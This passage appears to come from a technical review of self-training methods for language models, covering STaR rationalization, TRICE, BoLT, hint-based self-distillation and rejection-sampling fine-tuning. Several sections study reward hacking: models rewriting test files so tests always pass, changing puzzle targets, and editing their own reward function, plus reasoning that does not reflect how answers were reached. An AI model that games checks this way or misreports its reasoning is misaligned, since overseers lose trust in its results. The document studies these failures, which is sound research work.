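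HSL's uneven results are also ambiguous. The agent did worse at putting away two objects than one. It may lack the skill for the longer task, or it may stop after the first object because its training data so often ended there. Only the second explanation would mean that training had pulled the agent toward the easier goal. The agent's behaviour in failed runs could show which explanation is right, but Li and colleagues report only success rates by task type.

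Repeated relabeling gives any such pull more chances to build up. *AgentHER* twice collected and relabeled new failures from its own trained model, and success on WebArena commands rose from 26.5% after the first round of training to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of runs with an acceptable new goal fell from 71.5% to 66.0%, which the paper attributes to the improved model's failures being harder to relabel. The paper does not track whether the new goals became easier from one round to the next.

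## Rationalization: reasoning written after seeing the answer

Rationalization keeps the task in a record and changes the reasoning, which the model writes after seeing the correct answer. The model therefore writes the reasoning with information it won't have when someone asks it a new question. Rationalization still looks safer than rewriting the instruction, which changes the task the record demonstrates, because it keeps the question and answer the developers care about.

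### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced rationalization as part of a training loop called the Self-Taught Reasoner. They had thousands of questions with answers but only a handful of written rationales. A round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer.
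3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale in the same style. In a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option.
4. The program keeps the hinted attempts that end in the correct answer and deletes the hint from their prompts.
5. It fine-tunes the original model, not the latest one, on both sets of records.
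6. The fine-tuned model writes the attempts for the next round. The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving.

Without steps 3 and 4, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

The results are dated because they come from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that was weak at reasoning. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

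| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence about rationalization, because hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions and the run that used them had ten extra rounds. The gain of 0.6 percentage points is about eight of the 1,319 test questions. On CommonsenseQA, hinted rationales covered 8.5% of the training questions, so the gain of 3.7 points is better evidence.

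Rationalization had a clearer effect on arithmetic, where the model added two numbers by writing out each column and carry. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master one length before making progress on the next. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without the working. When the researchers later added longer sums to its training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never practised.

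A mistake in the written working almost always gives a wrong sum, so checking the answer also checks most of the reasoning. Checking the answer is a much weaker test of the reasoning when a question has five options, because a guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues list several kinds of bad rationale that ended in the correct CommonsenseQA answer. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something one gets from learning about science, that learning about science increases knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge". It never explained why that option was better than "see things differently". In another case, its reason for choosing "tree" as the place where a small dog would bark was that squirrels are not small dogs.

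One revealing failure came from runs where the researchers left some hints in the training prompts so that the model would keep the ability to use them. Asked where a man might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", the hinted option.

Twenty crowdworkers also ranked rationales by how well they justified the answer. They were 30% more likely to rank a STaR-trained model's rationales above the original model's. But this STaR model was trained without rationalization, so we can't use the result to judge reasoning learned from hints.

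### The rationale as a hidden variable

Suppose a model writes rationale $r$ for question $x$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and then gives the correct answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$. Its overall chance of success is a sum over all the rationales it could write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

The training data contain the question and the answer but not the rationale, which makes the rationale a hidden variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use this view to derive how training should treat it. If the objective is to maximize the logarithm of $p(y \mid x)$, then the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

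$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p(r, y \mid x), \qquad p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The posterior $p(r \mid x, y)$ is the share of rationale $r$ among the correct attempts the model makes *without* a hint. A program can sample from it by letting the model answer unaided and discarding the wrong answers.

Zelikman and colleagues start from a slightly different objective, the expected number of correct answers. For each question, its gradient is the expression above multiplied by $p(y \mid x)$. Both objectives give a question's rationales the same relative weights, but theirs gives less weight to hard questions. Other things being equal, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts a fiftieth as much as one it gets right half the time. Phan and colleagues argue that this leads STaR to ignore questions it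 can't yet solve.

Rationalization brings those questions back. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as sampling from $p(r \mid x, y)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$, and suggest that it could count as an off-policy estimate of the same objective. But a prompt that contains the answer produces rationales from a distribution $q(r \mid x, y)$, which depends on how the network responds to such prompts and need not equal the posterior $p(r \mid x, y)$. If the two were equal, training on hinted rationales would follow the correct gradient, and the model's having seen the answer would do no harm.

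When they differ, the average update is $\sum_r q(r \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p(r, y \mid x)$. At the optimum of this update, the model produces the same rationales without the hint, at the same frequencies, as it did with the hint. This is a different objective from answering correctly. The check in step 4 doesn't restore the intended objective, because a hinted attempt can pass by copying the answer from the prompt.

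### Weighting the hinted rationales

Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. Each sample counts in proportion to its probability under the right distribution divided by its probability under the one that produced it. Here the weight is

$$w(r) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{q(r \mid x, y)}.$$

Consider a question with two useful rationales. One works backward from the answer and merely asserts that it fits. The other is sound.

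| Rationale | Probability without hint | Success without hint | Probability with hint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.00083 |
| Sound | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

In 100 hinted attempts, there are 60 backward rationales and 20 sound ones, so uncorrected training uses the backward rationale three times as often. The correction gives each sound sample a weight of 0.225 and each backward sample a weight of 0.00083, a ratio of 270 to one. The total weight is then 4.5 for the sound samples and 0.05 for the backward ones. The sound rationale therefore has 90 times as much influence after the correction, which matches the ratio in the posterior.

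Suppose that no other rationale works without the hint and that training leaves the two success rates unchanged. The untrained model then answers correctly less than 5% of the time. A model that copies the hinted rationales at their hinted frequencies is right 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 48% of the time, and a model that copies the posterior is right 90% of the time. Training on the wrong distribution can therefore greatly improve a weak model, which may be why rationalization helped GPT-J, but it can still leave the model far less accurate than it could have become by training on the same questions and answers.

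The correction is harder to apply to real text. A rationale's weight is a product over its tokens, and long rationales tend to get much smaller weights than short ones, just as the exact correction shrank over the steps of Xu and colleagues' robot runs. In theory, rare samples with enormous weights balance this out, but a small batch usually contains none.

Phan and colleagues tried a method of this kind, which also trains the hinted writer. In some runs the rationales got shorter until they were empty. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted writer reasoned almost exactly as it would have without the hint, reached a wrong answer, and wrote the correct one instead. In one run, the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted text, which is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.61 nats for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final answer.

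### TRICE and BoLT

Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, avoids explicit weights. It stores one rationale per question, initially generated from a prompt with a hint. Each time a question comes up, the model writes a new rationale without the hint, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored rationale if it is correct.

If the model's weights stayed fixed, the distribution of stored rationales would converge to the posterior. In the example above, unhinted attempts succeed with the sound rationale 90 times as often as with the backward one, so replacements arrive in the right proportion. But only one attempt in 22 succeeds, and until one does, the model may keep training on a hinted rationale. For a question with a success rate of one in 1,000, the first success takes 1,000 visits on average. The hint's influence therefore lasts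 longest on the hardest questions, the ones rationalization is meant for. TRICE also has a version that lowers the probability of failed attempts, which reduces the noise in the updates.

With PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, TRICE reached 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR. By the end of training, TRICE had found a valid rationale for 98.8% of the training questions, and STaR for 80.2%. Across 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8% accuracy and STaR 62.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction, because STaR also trained repeatedly on the same rationales and largely memorized them. On GSM8K, sampling four attempts without hints and training on the correct ones reached 77.9%, higher than TRICE. The researchers trained only a prefix to the prompt and did not formally assess the quality of the reasoning.

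*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band et al., 2025) introduces BoLT, which uses importance weights on ordinary web text. It treats a passage as the outcome and the unstated thinking behind it as the hidden variable. A single model learns both to write a thought after reading the passage and to predict the passage after reading a thought. For each passage $X$, BoLT samples $K$ thoughts with the passage in view. It gives each thought $Z$ the weight $p(Z, X)/q(Z \mid X)$ and draws one in proportion to the weights. The model then trains on that thought, placed before the passage.

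With $K = 1$, weighting corrects nothing because the program has only one thought to choose from. As $K$ grows, the distribution of chosen thoughts approaches the posterior. But weighting can only select rationales that the hinted model wrote. In the worked example, four hinted samples contain no sound rationale 41% of the time, and eight contain none 17% of the time.

Ruan and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight samples per passage when training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. Performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose with each increase. With four samples, it also improved over three rounds of training, and over a fourth if they fine-tuned the model on MATH problems before testing. But accuracy on GSM8K got worse over the rounds unless they fine-tuned the model for that test. They suspect that so much mathematical text had weakened the model's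 understanding of ordinary language. They also warn that repeatedly training a model on its own thoughts could amplify its biases.

### Self-distillation from a hint

In a newer family of methods, called on-policy self-distillation, a model with a hint teaches the same model without one, and the student doesn't copy hinted text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works on these methods. The hint is "privileged information", which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available during training but not at test time. It can be a reference solution, an error message or a comment on a failed attempt.

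The model first attempts the question without the hint. A copy of the model, the teacher, then reads the question, the hint and the attempt. It writes nothing, but at every token it computes the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training moves the unhinted model, the student, toward those probabilities:

$$L = \sum_t D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid x, c, a_{<t})\bigr).$$

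Here $a_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$, $c$ is the hint, and $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions. The student gets a correction at every token of its own attempts, so it isn't trained on text it would seldom write, and no larger model is needed. The target comes from a hinted model, though, so it can still be the wrong one.

Bayes' rule gives the right target for a teacher whose hint is the correct answer. If the teacher followed the posterior exactly, its probability for a token divided by the student's would equal the chance of success after that token divided by the chance before it. For example, if writing "wait" at some point raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the teacher should write it there 1.25 times as often as the student. In practice, Robert and Qader report that a teacher that has the solution assigns less probability to words such as "wait"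 and "maybe", because it has nothing left to work out. The student then loses words that help it search for an answer.

This matters less when the hint concerns a particular mistake. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that complete tasks over many steps. After a failure, the model reads the whole run, chooses at most three steps that caused the failure, and writes advice for each. The teacher sees the history up to a chosen step plus the advice for that step. The student learns only from the chosen steps, because an agent's actions after a mistake belong to a situation that good advice would have prevented.

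With a four-billion-parameter model, this raised average success from 25.9% to 41.9% on BFCL v3, which tests function calling over several turns of conversation, and from 6.0% to 18.5% on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. GRPO reached 31.6% on BFCL and 7.5% on AppWorld. SDPO, the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, reached 30.8% and 9.7% when its teacher used hindsight feedback to correct the whole run. In a separate check, inserting advice just before the chosen step of a failed BFCL run raised success by 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 points when the same advice was given at the start of a new run.

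The hints can be wrong, and no answer key checks them. A larger model judged 90.7% of the steps chosen in HINT-SD to be relevant to the failure, but in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), about a third of the model's hints to itself were incorrect or empty. Results also depend on how a method uses the hint. *H²SD* (2026) varies both the teacher's context and the student's update according to whether the attempt was correct. Swapping the two treatments lowered performance and made the model's outputs much less varied.

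### Correct answers that teach bad habits

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a hint affects a model's reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time, and counted occurrences of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

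| What the model saw | Score | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in words expressing doubt comes from the shorter answers, but the rate of such words also fell, from about 1.4 to 0.5 per 100 tokens.

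The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either without help or with the full solution in view. After training on the unaided answers, its score on AIME24, a competition exam, went from 54.8% to 51.0%. After training on the answers written with the solution in view, its score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. AIME24 has only thirty questions, and Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points, but the second drop is more than twice that. The score also fell from 92.2% to 65.5% on a set of 500 easier problems.

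The hinted answers were shorter and more confident, so this comparison can't show that the missing doubt caused the harm. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words that applied even to correct answers. Performance dropped, though less than with SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing the words contributes to the harm, although the penalty also shortened the answers.

Self-distillation had a similar effect. With the full solution as the hint, SDPO cut the same model's AIME24 performance by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Giving the teacher only the final write-up made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

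The harm depends on how varied the questions are, because a model can skip the search only on familiar kinds of problem. SDPO had done better than GRPO on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a different model trained with SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems, with answers up to eight times shorter, but fell behind GRPO on 512. Even after training on the full set of 14,000, it did worse on exam problems outside the training set than it had before training.

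An earlier experiment with model judges fits this pattern. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reason about which of two answers people would prefer. On held-out examples from the training dataset, fine-tuning on rationales written with knowledge of the verdict worked much better than fine-tuning on rationales the model had produced without it. But on a broader benchmark, the judge trained with knowledge of the verdict did worse than the original model. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reproduce an unfamiliar kind of rationale on examples like those in training and couldn't do so on new ones.

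A model's success rate can also rise while its solutions become less varied. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which the hint was one of the model's own correct answers. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A correct answer drawn at random usually uses the model's most common approach, so the training reinforces that approach and rarer ones disappear.

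### How much to show the teacher

Robert and Qader draw a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will perceive at test time. A driving program that knows the exact position of every car can teach one that has only a camera, because the positions are visible in the image. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may not meet this condition, because the student can't simply read it from the question.

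They use this rule to rank hints by risk, with the bare final answer as the riskiest and error feedback among the safest, but acknowledge that the evidence for the ranking is incomplete. Some results conflict with the ranking. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a task with answers in base 9. When the teacher saw full reference solutions, the student could pick up the habit of calculating in base 9, at a rate of 7% when the teacher stayed frozen and 100% when it followed the student's changes most closely. With only the final answer as a hint, the rate never rose above 3%. The bare answer contains less for the student to copy, though it may be a poor guide to reasoning.

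The jump from 7% to 100% suggests a feedback loop. The student picks up a habit from the teacher, the teacher's weights move toward the student's, and the teacher's next training signal contains more of the habit. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when the habit was confidence. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, answers got shorter and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher.

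*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) argues that a complete solution mixes reusable relations with one particular answer, order of steps and choice of words. It proposes showing the teacher only the structure of the problem-solving. Robert and Qader also cite a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a strong model taught a weaker one. The score on a general knowledge test was 63.0 when the teacher had no hint, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints that described the steps without carrying them out.

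### Less faithful, or just more confident?

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments in which a model could still reach the correct answer after its written reasoning was cut short, corrupted or paraphrased. In such cases, the text may be justifying an answer the model reached in some other way. Rationalization trains a model on justifications of this kind, so it might make the model's reasoning less faithful, but there seems to be no published experiment that trains matched models on hinted and unhinted rationales and then disrupts the reasoning of each.

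The indirect evidence is mixed. The "train station" answer and the pasted answers in Phan and colleagues' runs show that a model with a hint can write reasoning that has no bearing on its answer. Training on such text could teach a model that the answer needn't follow from the reasoning. But neither case shows what the model does later, when it has no hint to copy. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned model expressed less doubt while making more mistakes, so its reasoning probably misled readers about its reliability. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the reasoning determined the answers.

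A more obvious fault would be the student referring to information it doesn't have. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) checked for this on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and found that the share of runs that leaked privileged information did not increase during training. This is reassuring about explicit leaks, but the student can still pick up a confident style without mentioning the hint.

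A model's reasoning style can also change without its goal changing. Kim and colleagues' model still tried to answer the exam questions, and its training rewarded no other aim. It failed because it had learned a way of reasoning that works when the solution is visible. The penalty experiment supports this reading, since suppressing words of doubt lowered performance even though correct answers still earned the reward. Under the distinction used for CoinRun, this is a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. Similarly, in the hidden-variable example, the optimum shifts toward worse rationales, but each one still ends in the answer the developers want.

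A model with a changed goal might try to make any proposed answer look justified. It would defend a user's wrong suggestion even when it could have found the right answer itself. The STaR runs with hints left in the prompts come closest to training this goal. But the hint was always right, just as the coin was always at the far right, so we can't tell from these runs whether the model was following the hint or trying to be correct. Standard STaR deletes the hint, so the model gets no practice defending an answer that someone else supplies, though it may still learn to write justifications for its own guesses.

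## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: training on the answers that passed

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on sampled answers that pass a check. The check can use an answer key, a set of tests, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or another language model. STaR without its hints is an early version. Each kept answer stays paired with the question it originally answered, so any change in what the model pursues has to come from which answers are kept.

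### The procedure and where developers use it

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as very widely used and poorly documented. A round goes as follows:

1. The developers choose a set of prompts, often ones from an earlier stage of training.
2. The current model writes several answers to each prompt. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
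3. The checker scores every answer.
4. A program selects the answers to keep.
5. The model trains on them with the ordinary supervised loss.

If the checker only separates right from wrong, step 4 can keep every right answer. If it gives scores, the program can keep either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. The two rules can select different answers. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, the second rule keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, because its best answer scored only 0.6.

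OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models are early examples of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) lists the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families among recent users, and notes that developers also use the method to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. When a stronger model is available, developers can filter and train on its answers instead, which is a form of distillation.

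### What a perfect fit learns

Suppose the model writes answer $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the checker passes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The kept answers then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,c(x,y),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the model's pass rate on the problem. A perfect fit reproduces these proportions, so it is the model's own distribution, conditioned on passing. If the checker is always right, this is a good result. The model now solves the problem every time and uses each correct solution as often as before, relative to the others.

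The same distribution appeared earlier as the posterior in the hidden-variable account of rationales. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore treats rejection sampling as one half of an expectation-maximization algorithm. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also outcome-conditioned imitation with a single command, "pass", so averaging over commands does no harm.

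After a perfect fit, a second round on the same problems would change nothing, because everything the model writes now passes. In practice the model picks up ways of approaching problems, and then it meets new problems on which each approach passes only some of the time. Let approach $k$ make up a share $s_k$ of the model's attempts and pass at rate $r_k$. If training changes the shares but not the pass rates, one round gives

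$$s_k' = \frac{s_k\,r_k}{\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \sum_j s_j\,r_j.$$

After $n$ rounds, approach $k$'s share of attempts is proportional to $s_k r_k^n$, so any advantage in pass rate compounds. Each round raises the overall pass rate by the variance of the $r_k$ across attempts divided by $\bar r$. The overall rate therefore never falls, and it stops rising once all the approaches still in use pass equally often. An approach with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because the filter can select only from attempts the model already makes.

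Real training is more complicated than this, and researchers are working on better descriptions of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### A shortcut that always passes

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its attempts at coding problems, such as editing the test file so that every test always passes. In the other 90%, it works honestly and passes 30% of the time. Each round of fine-tuning on the passing answers multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

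| | Share of attempts using the shortcut | Pass rate | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| After round 1 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| After round 2 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| After round 3 | 80% | 86% | 6% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady progress, even though the share of problems the model really solves falls by more than three-quarters. The training has worked as designed, but it optimizes for passing the checker, and cheating is the best way to pass in this case.

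Most bad habits produce passing answers less often than good work does, so the same arithmetic makes them rarer. On multiple-choice questions with five options, a guess is right 20% of the time. If sound reasoning is right 60% of the time and the model starts by guessing on half the questions, its guessing falls to 25%, 10% and then 4% over three rounds. Every round still keeps some lucky guesses, but their share shrinks without anyone having to identify them.

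But the outcome depends on how often the alternative succeeds. On harder questions, where sound reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, the same guess is twice as likely to pass, and the share of guessing grows from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds. So a filter that improves a model's habits on easy problems can worsen them on hard ones.

Models also seem to cheat more often on hard problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with loopholes whose use a program can detect. The rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that a filter will keep the most hacks on problems where honest attempts are least likely to pass.

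### Countdown-Code: a small seed

The shortcut example assumes that the model cheats in a tenth of its attempts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the starting share is much smaller. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach.

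The environment computes two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the *original* puzzle. Training uses only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, nearly 190, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers trained smaller models on the kept attempts, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO to train them on 4,000 new puzzles.

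Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The others got better at the puzzles, even though the loophole was available. With the fine-tuning stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still started with hacking rates near zero, but ended above 96%, and their puzzle-solving rates collapsed. This fits the arithmetic of repeated selection. If honest work passes half the time, ten ideal rounds raise a hack from 1.2% of attempts to 93%, but selection can't increase a behaviour that the model never tries.

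The kept attempts also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target.

Susceptibility varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time. To test whether the resistant models had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three percentages, though more slowly at 5%. Two other small models levelled off at a lower rate when 5% of the examples were hacks. The often-quoted figure of 1% was therefore enough for some models but not for others.

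In this setting, removing the hacks before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. (In the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and incorrect tests, by contrast, training on honest solutions alone increased hacking.) Penalizing detected hacks during reinforcement learning also worked, and required only a program that checks for edits to the files. Warnings in the prompt suppressed hacking too, but the stricter warning also reduced the rate of real solutions to zero.

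### Rare hacks and extra chances to find them

A filter can only amplify hacks that appear in the samples, so anything that helps a model find a rare hack matters more than the hack's initial frequency suggests. *Honesty to Subterfuge* tested this on a series of tasks that a model can game, using expert iteration, which repeats the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. In one version GPT-4o-mini just attempted the tasks, while in the other it could reflect on its earlier attempts within the same conversation and try again.

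Adding reflection made the trained model more inclined to game the tasks, including by editing its own reward function, the most serious case. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could also find such strategies through reflection without extra training. Reflection turns up solutions that a first attempt misses, which makes it useful for honest work as well as for gaming, and the filter keeps any solution that passes.

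### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Filtering shifts the training data toward easy problems even when the checker is perfectly accurate. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a pass rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.05. The model answers each problem four times. An easy problem contributes 3.6 correct answers on average and a hard one 0.2, so hard problems make up 0.2/3.8, or about 5%, of the training data, and about four in five of them contribute nothing.

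Taking more samples fixes only part of this. With 64 answers per problem, 96% of the hard problems have at least one correct answer, but the hard problems still supply only 5% of the data if the program keeps everything that passes. Keeping at most one answer per problem raises their share to 16%, even with only four samples per problem.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) documented this skew in part of MetaMathQA, a popular collection of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of them had no new answer in the filtered collection, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of the answers. The skew was milder on grade-school problems, where few questions are hard enough to be left without an answer.

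One remedy for the shortage of correct answers to hard problems is to keep sampling until there are enough. One version collects 40 correct answers for every problem. Another collects a number proportional to the failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for each easy problem. This is feasible because a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve over 90% of a set of test problems at least once in 100 attempts. When the datasets were all about 590,000 examples, both versions gave better average accuracy on six benchmarks than ordinary rejection sampling. Most of the models trained on this data had not generated it, so the result is more about filtering in general than self-training.

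Later work uses versions of the idea that need less compute. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples two answers to every problem, ten more for each problem still unsolved, and another hundred for each that remains unsolved after that. At the pass rates above (0.9 for easy problems and 0.05 for hard ones), if every correct answer were kept, this schedule would reverse the imbalance and give hard problems 63% of the data.

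Difficulty-aware sampling can fill the dataset with hacks when the checker is unreliable. If the model uses the shortcut described earlier in 10% of attempts, and honest attempts pass only 5% of the time on the hardest problems, the shortcut produces 0.1/0.145, or 69%, of the passing answers. Collecting 40 passing answers for each of these problems would add many hacks to the dataset, whereas ordinary sampling would have left most of these problems out. Tong and colleagues could reasonably ignore this risk because a mathematics problem with a known answer is hard to hack, though they acknowledge that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

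### Repeated rounds and narrower models

Repeated self-training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The usual measure of this range is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write small programs that transform text, such as names and dates, given two examples of the desired result. An interpreter checked the programs exactly on examples the model had not seen, so checker errors could not explain the results.

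| | Pass@8, easier tasks | Pass@64, easier tasks | Pass@8, harder tasks | Pass@64, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Training improves the model's results when it gets eight attempts per task but worsens them when it gets 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times and found the same reversal at 64 attempts every time. Averaged over these runs, the first round added 7.2 points to pass@8 on the easier tasks and the second added only 1.9. The experiment covers one small model, one artificial language and two rounds, so it can't show what a longer process would do.

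Both changes can happen together. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers its chance on another from 0.02 to 0.005. Average pass@8 rises from 49% to 52% because the model now almost always solves the first problem within 8 attempts. Average pass@64 falls from 86% to 64% because the model already solved the first problem almost every time within 64 attempts, and it now usually fails to solve the second.

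The likely cause of this loss is that training a network on some problems also changes how it answers others. An approach that works on many common problems supplies most of the kept answers, so the model comes to use it more often on all problems, including the few that need a different approach. If the model could fit each problem separately and perfectly, its pass rate would rise on every problem it can solve. A diverse training set doesn't guarantee a diverse model. The answers that Strozzi's filter kept became more varied from one round to the next, and the average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

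Gurung and colleagues tried to keep the rarer approaches in the data. They had a model list several approaches to a programming problem and write a full solution for each, then trained it on the solutions without the instruction to use a particular approach. They tested the trained model on problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Average pass@8 on hard problems from two held-out benchmarks |
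|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% |
| Correct answers from 4 varied approaches per problem | 6.7% or 7.6%, depending on the method |
| *Incorrect* answers from 4 varied approaches per problem | 5.0% or 5.4% |

In the last row, training only on wrong answers surprisingly worked better than training only on right ones, provided the wrong ones came from varied approaches. This suggests that for problems at the edge of a model's ability, having the right approach among those it can try may matter more than seeing it carried out without mistakes. The success rates are still low, and the result provides little evidence about problems the model can already solve, where it has less to learn from a wrong answer.

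### Models that check their own answers

Many tasks have no answer key or tests, so some developers have the model grade its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the value of this by comparing the accuracy of the kept answers with the accuracy of all the answers. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. For a pass-or-fail checker it equals

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{correct},\ \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{pass})},$$

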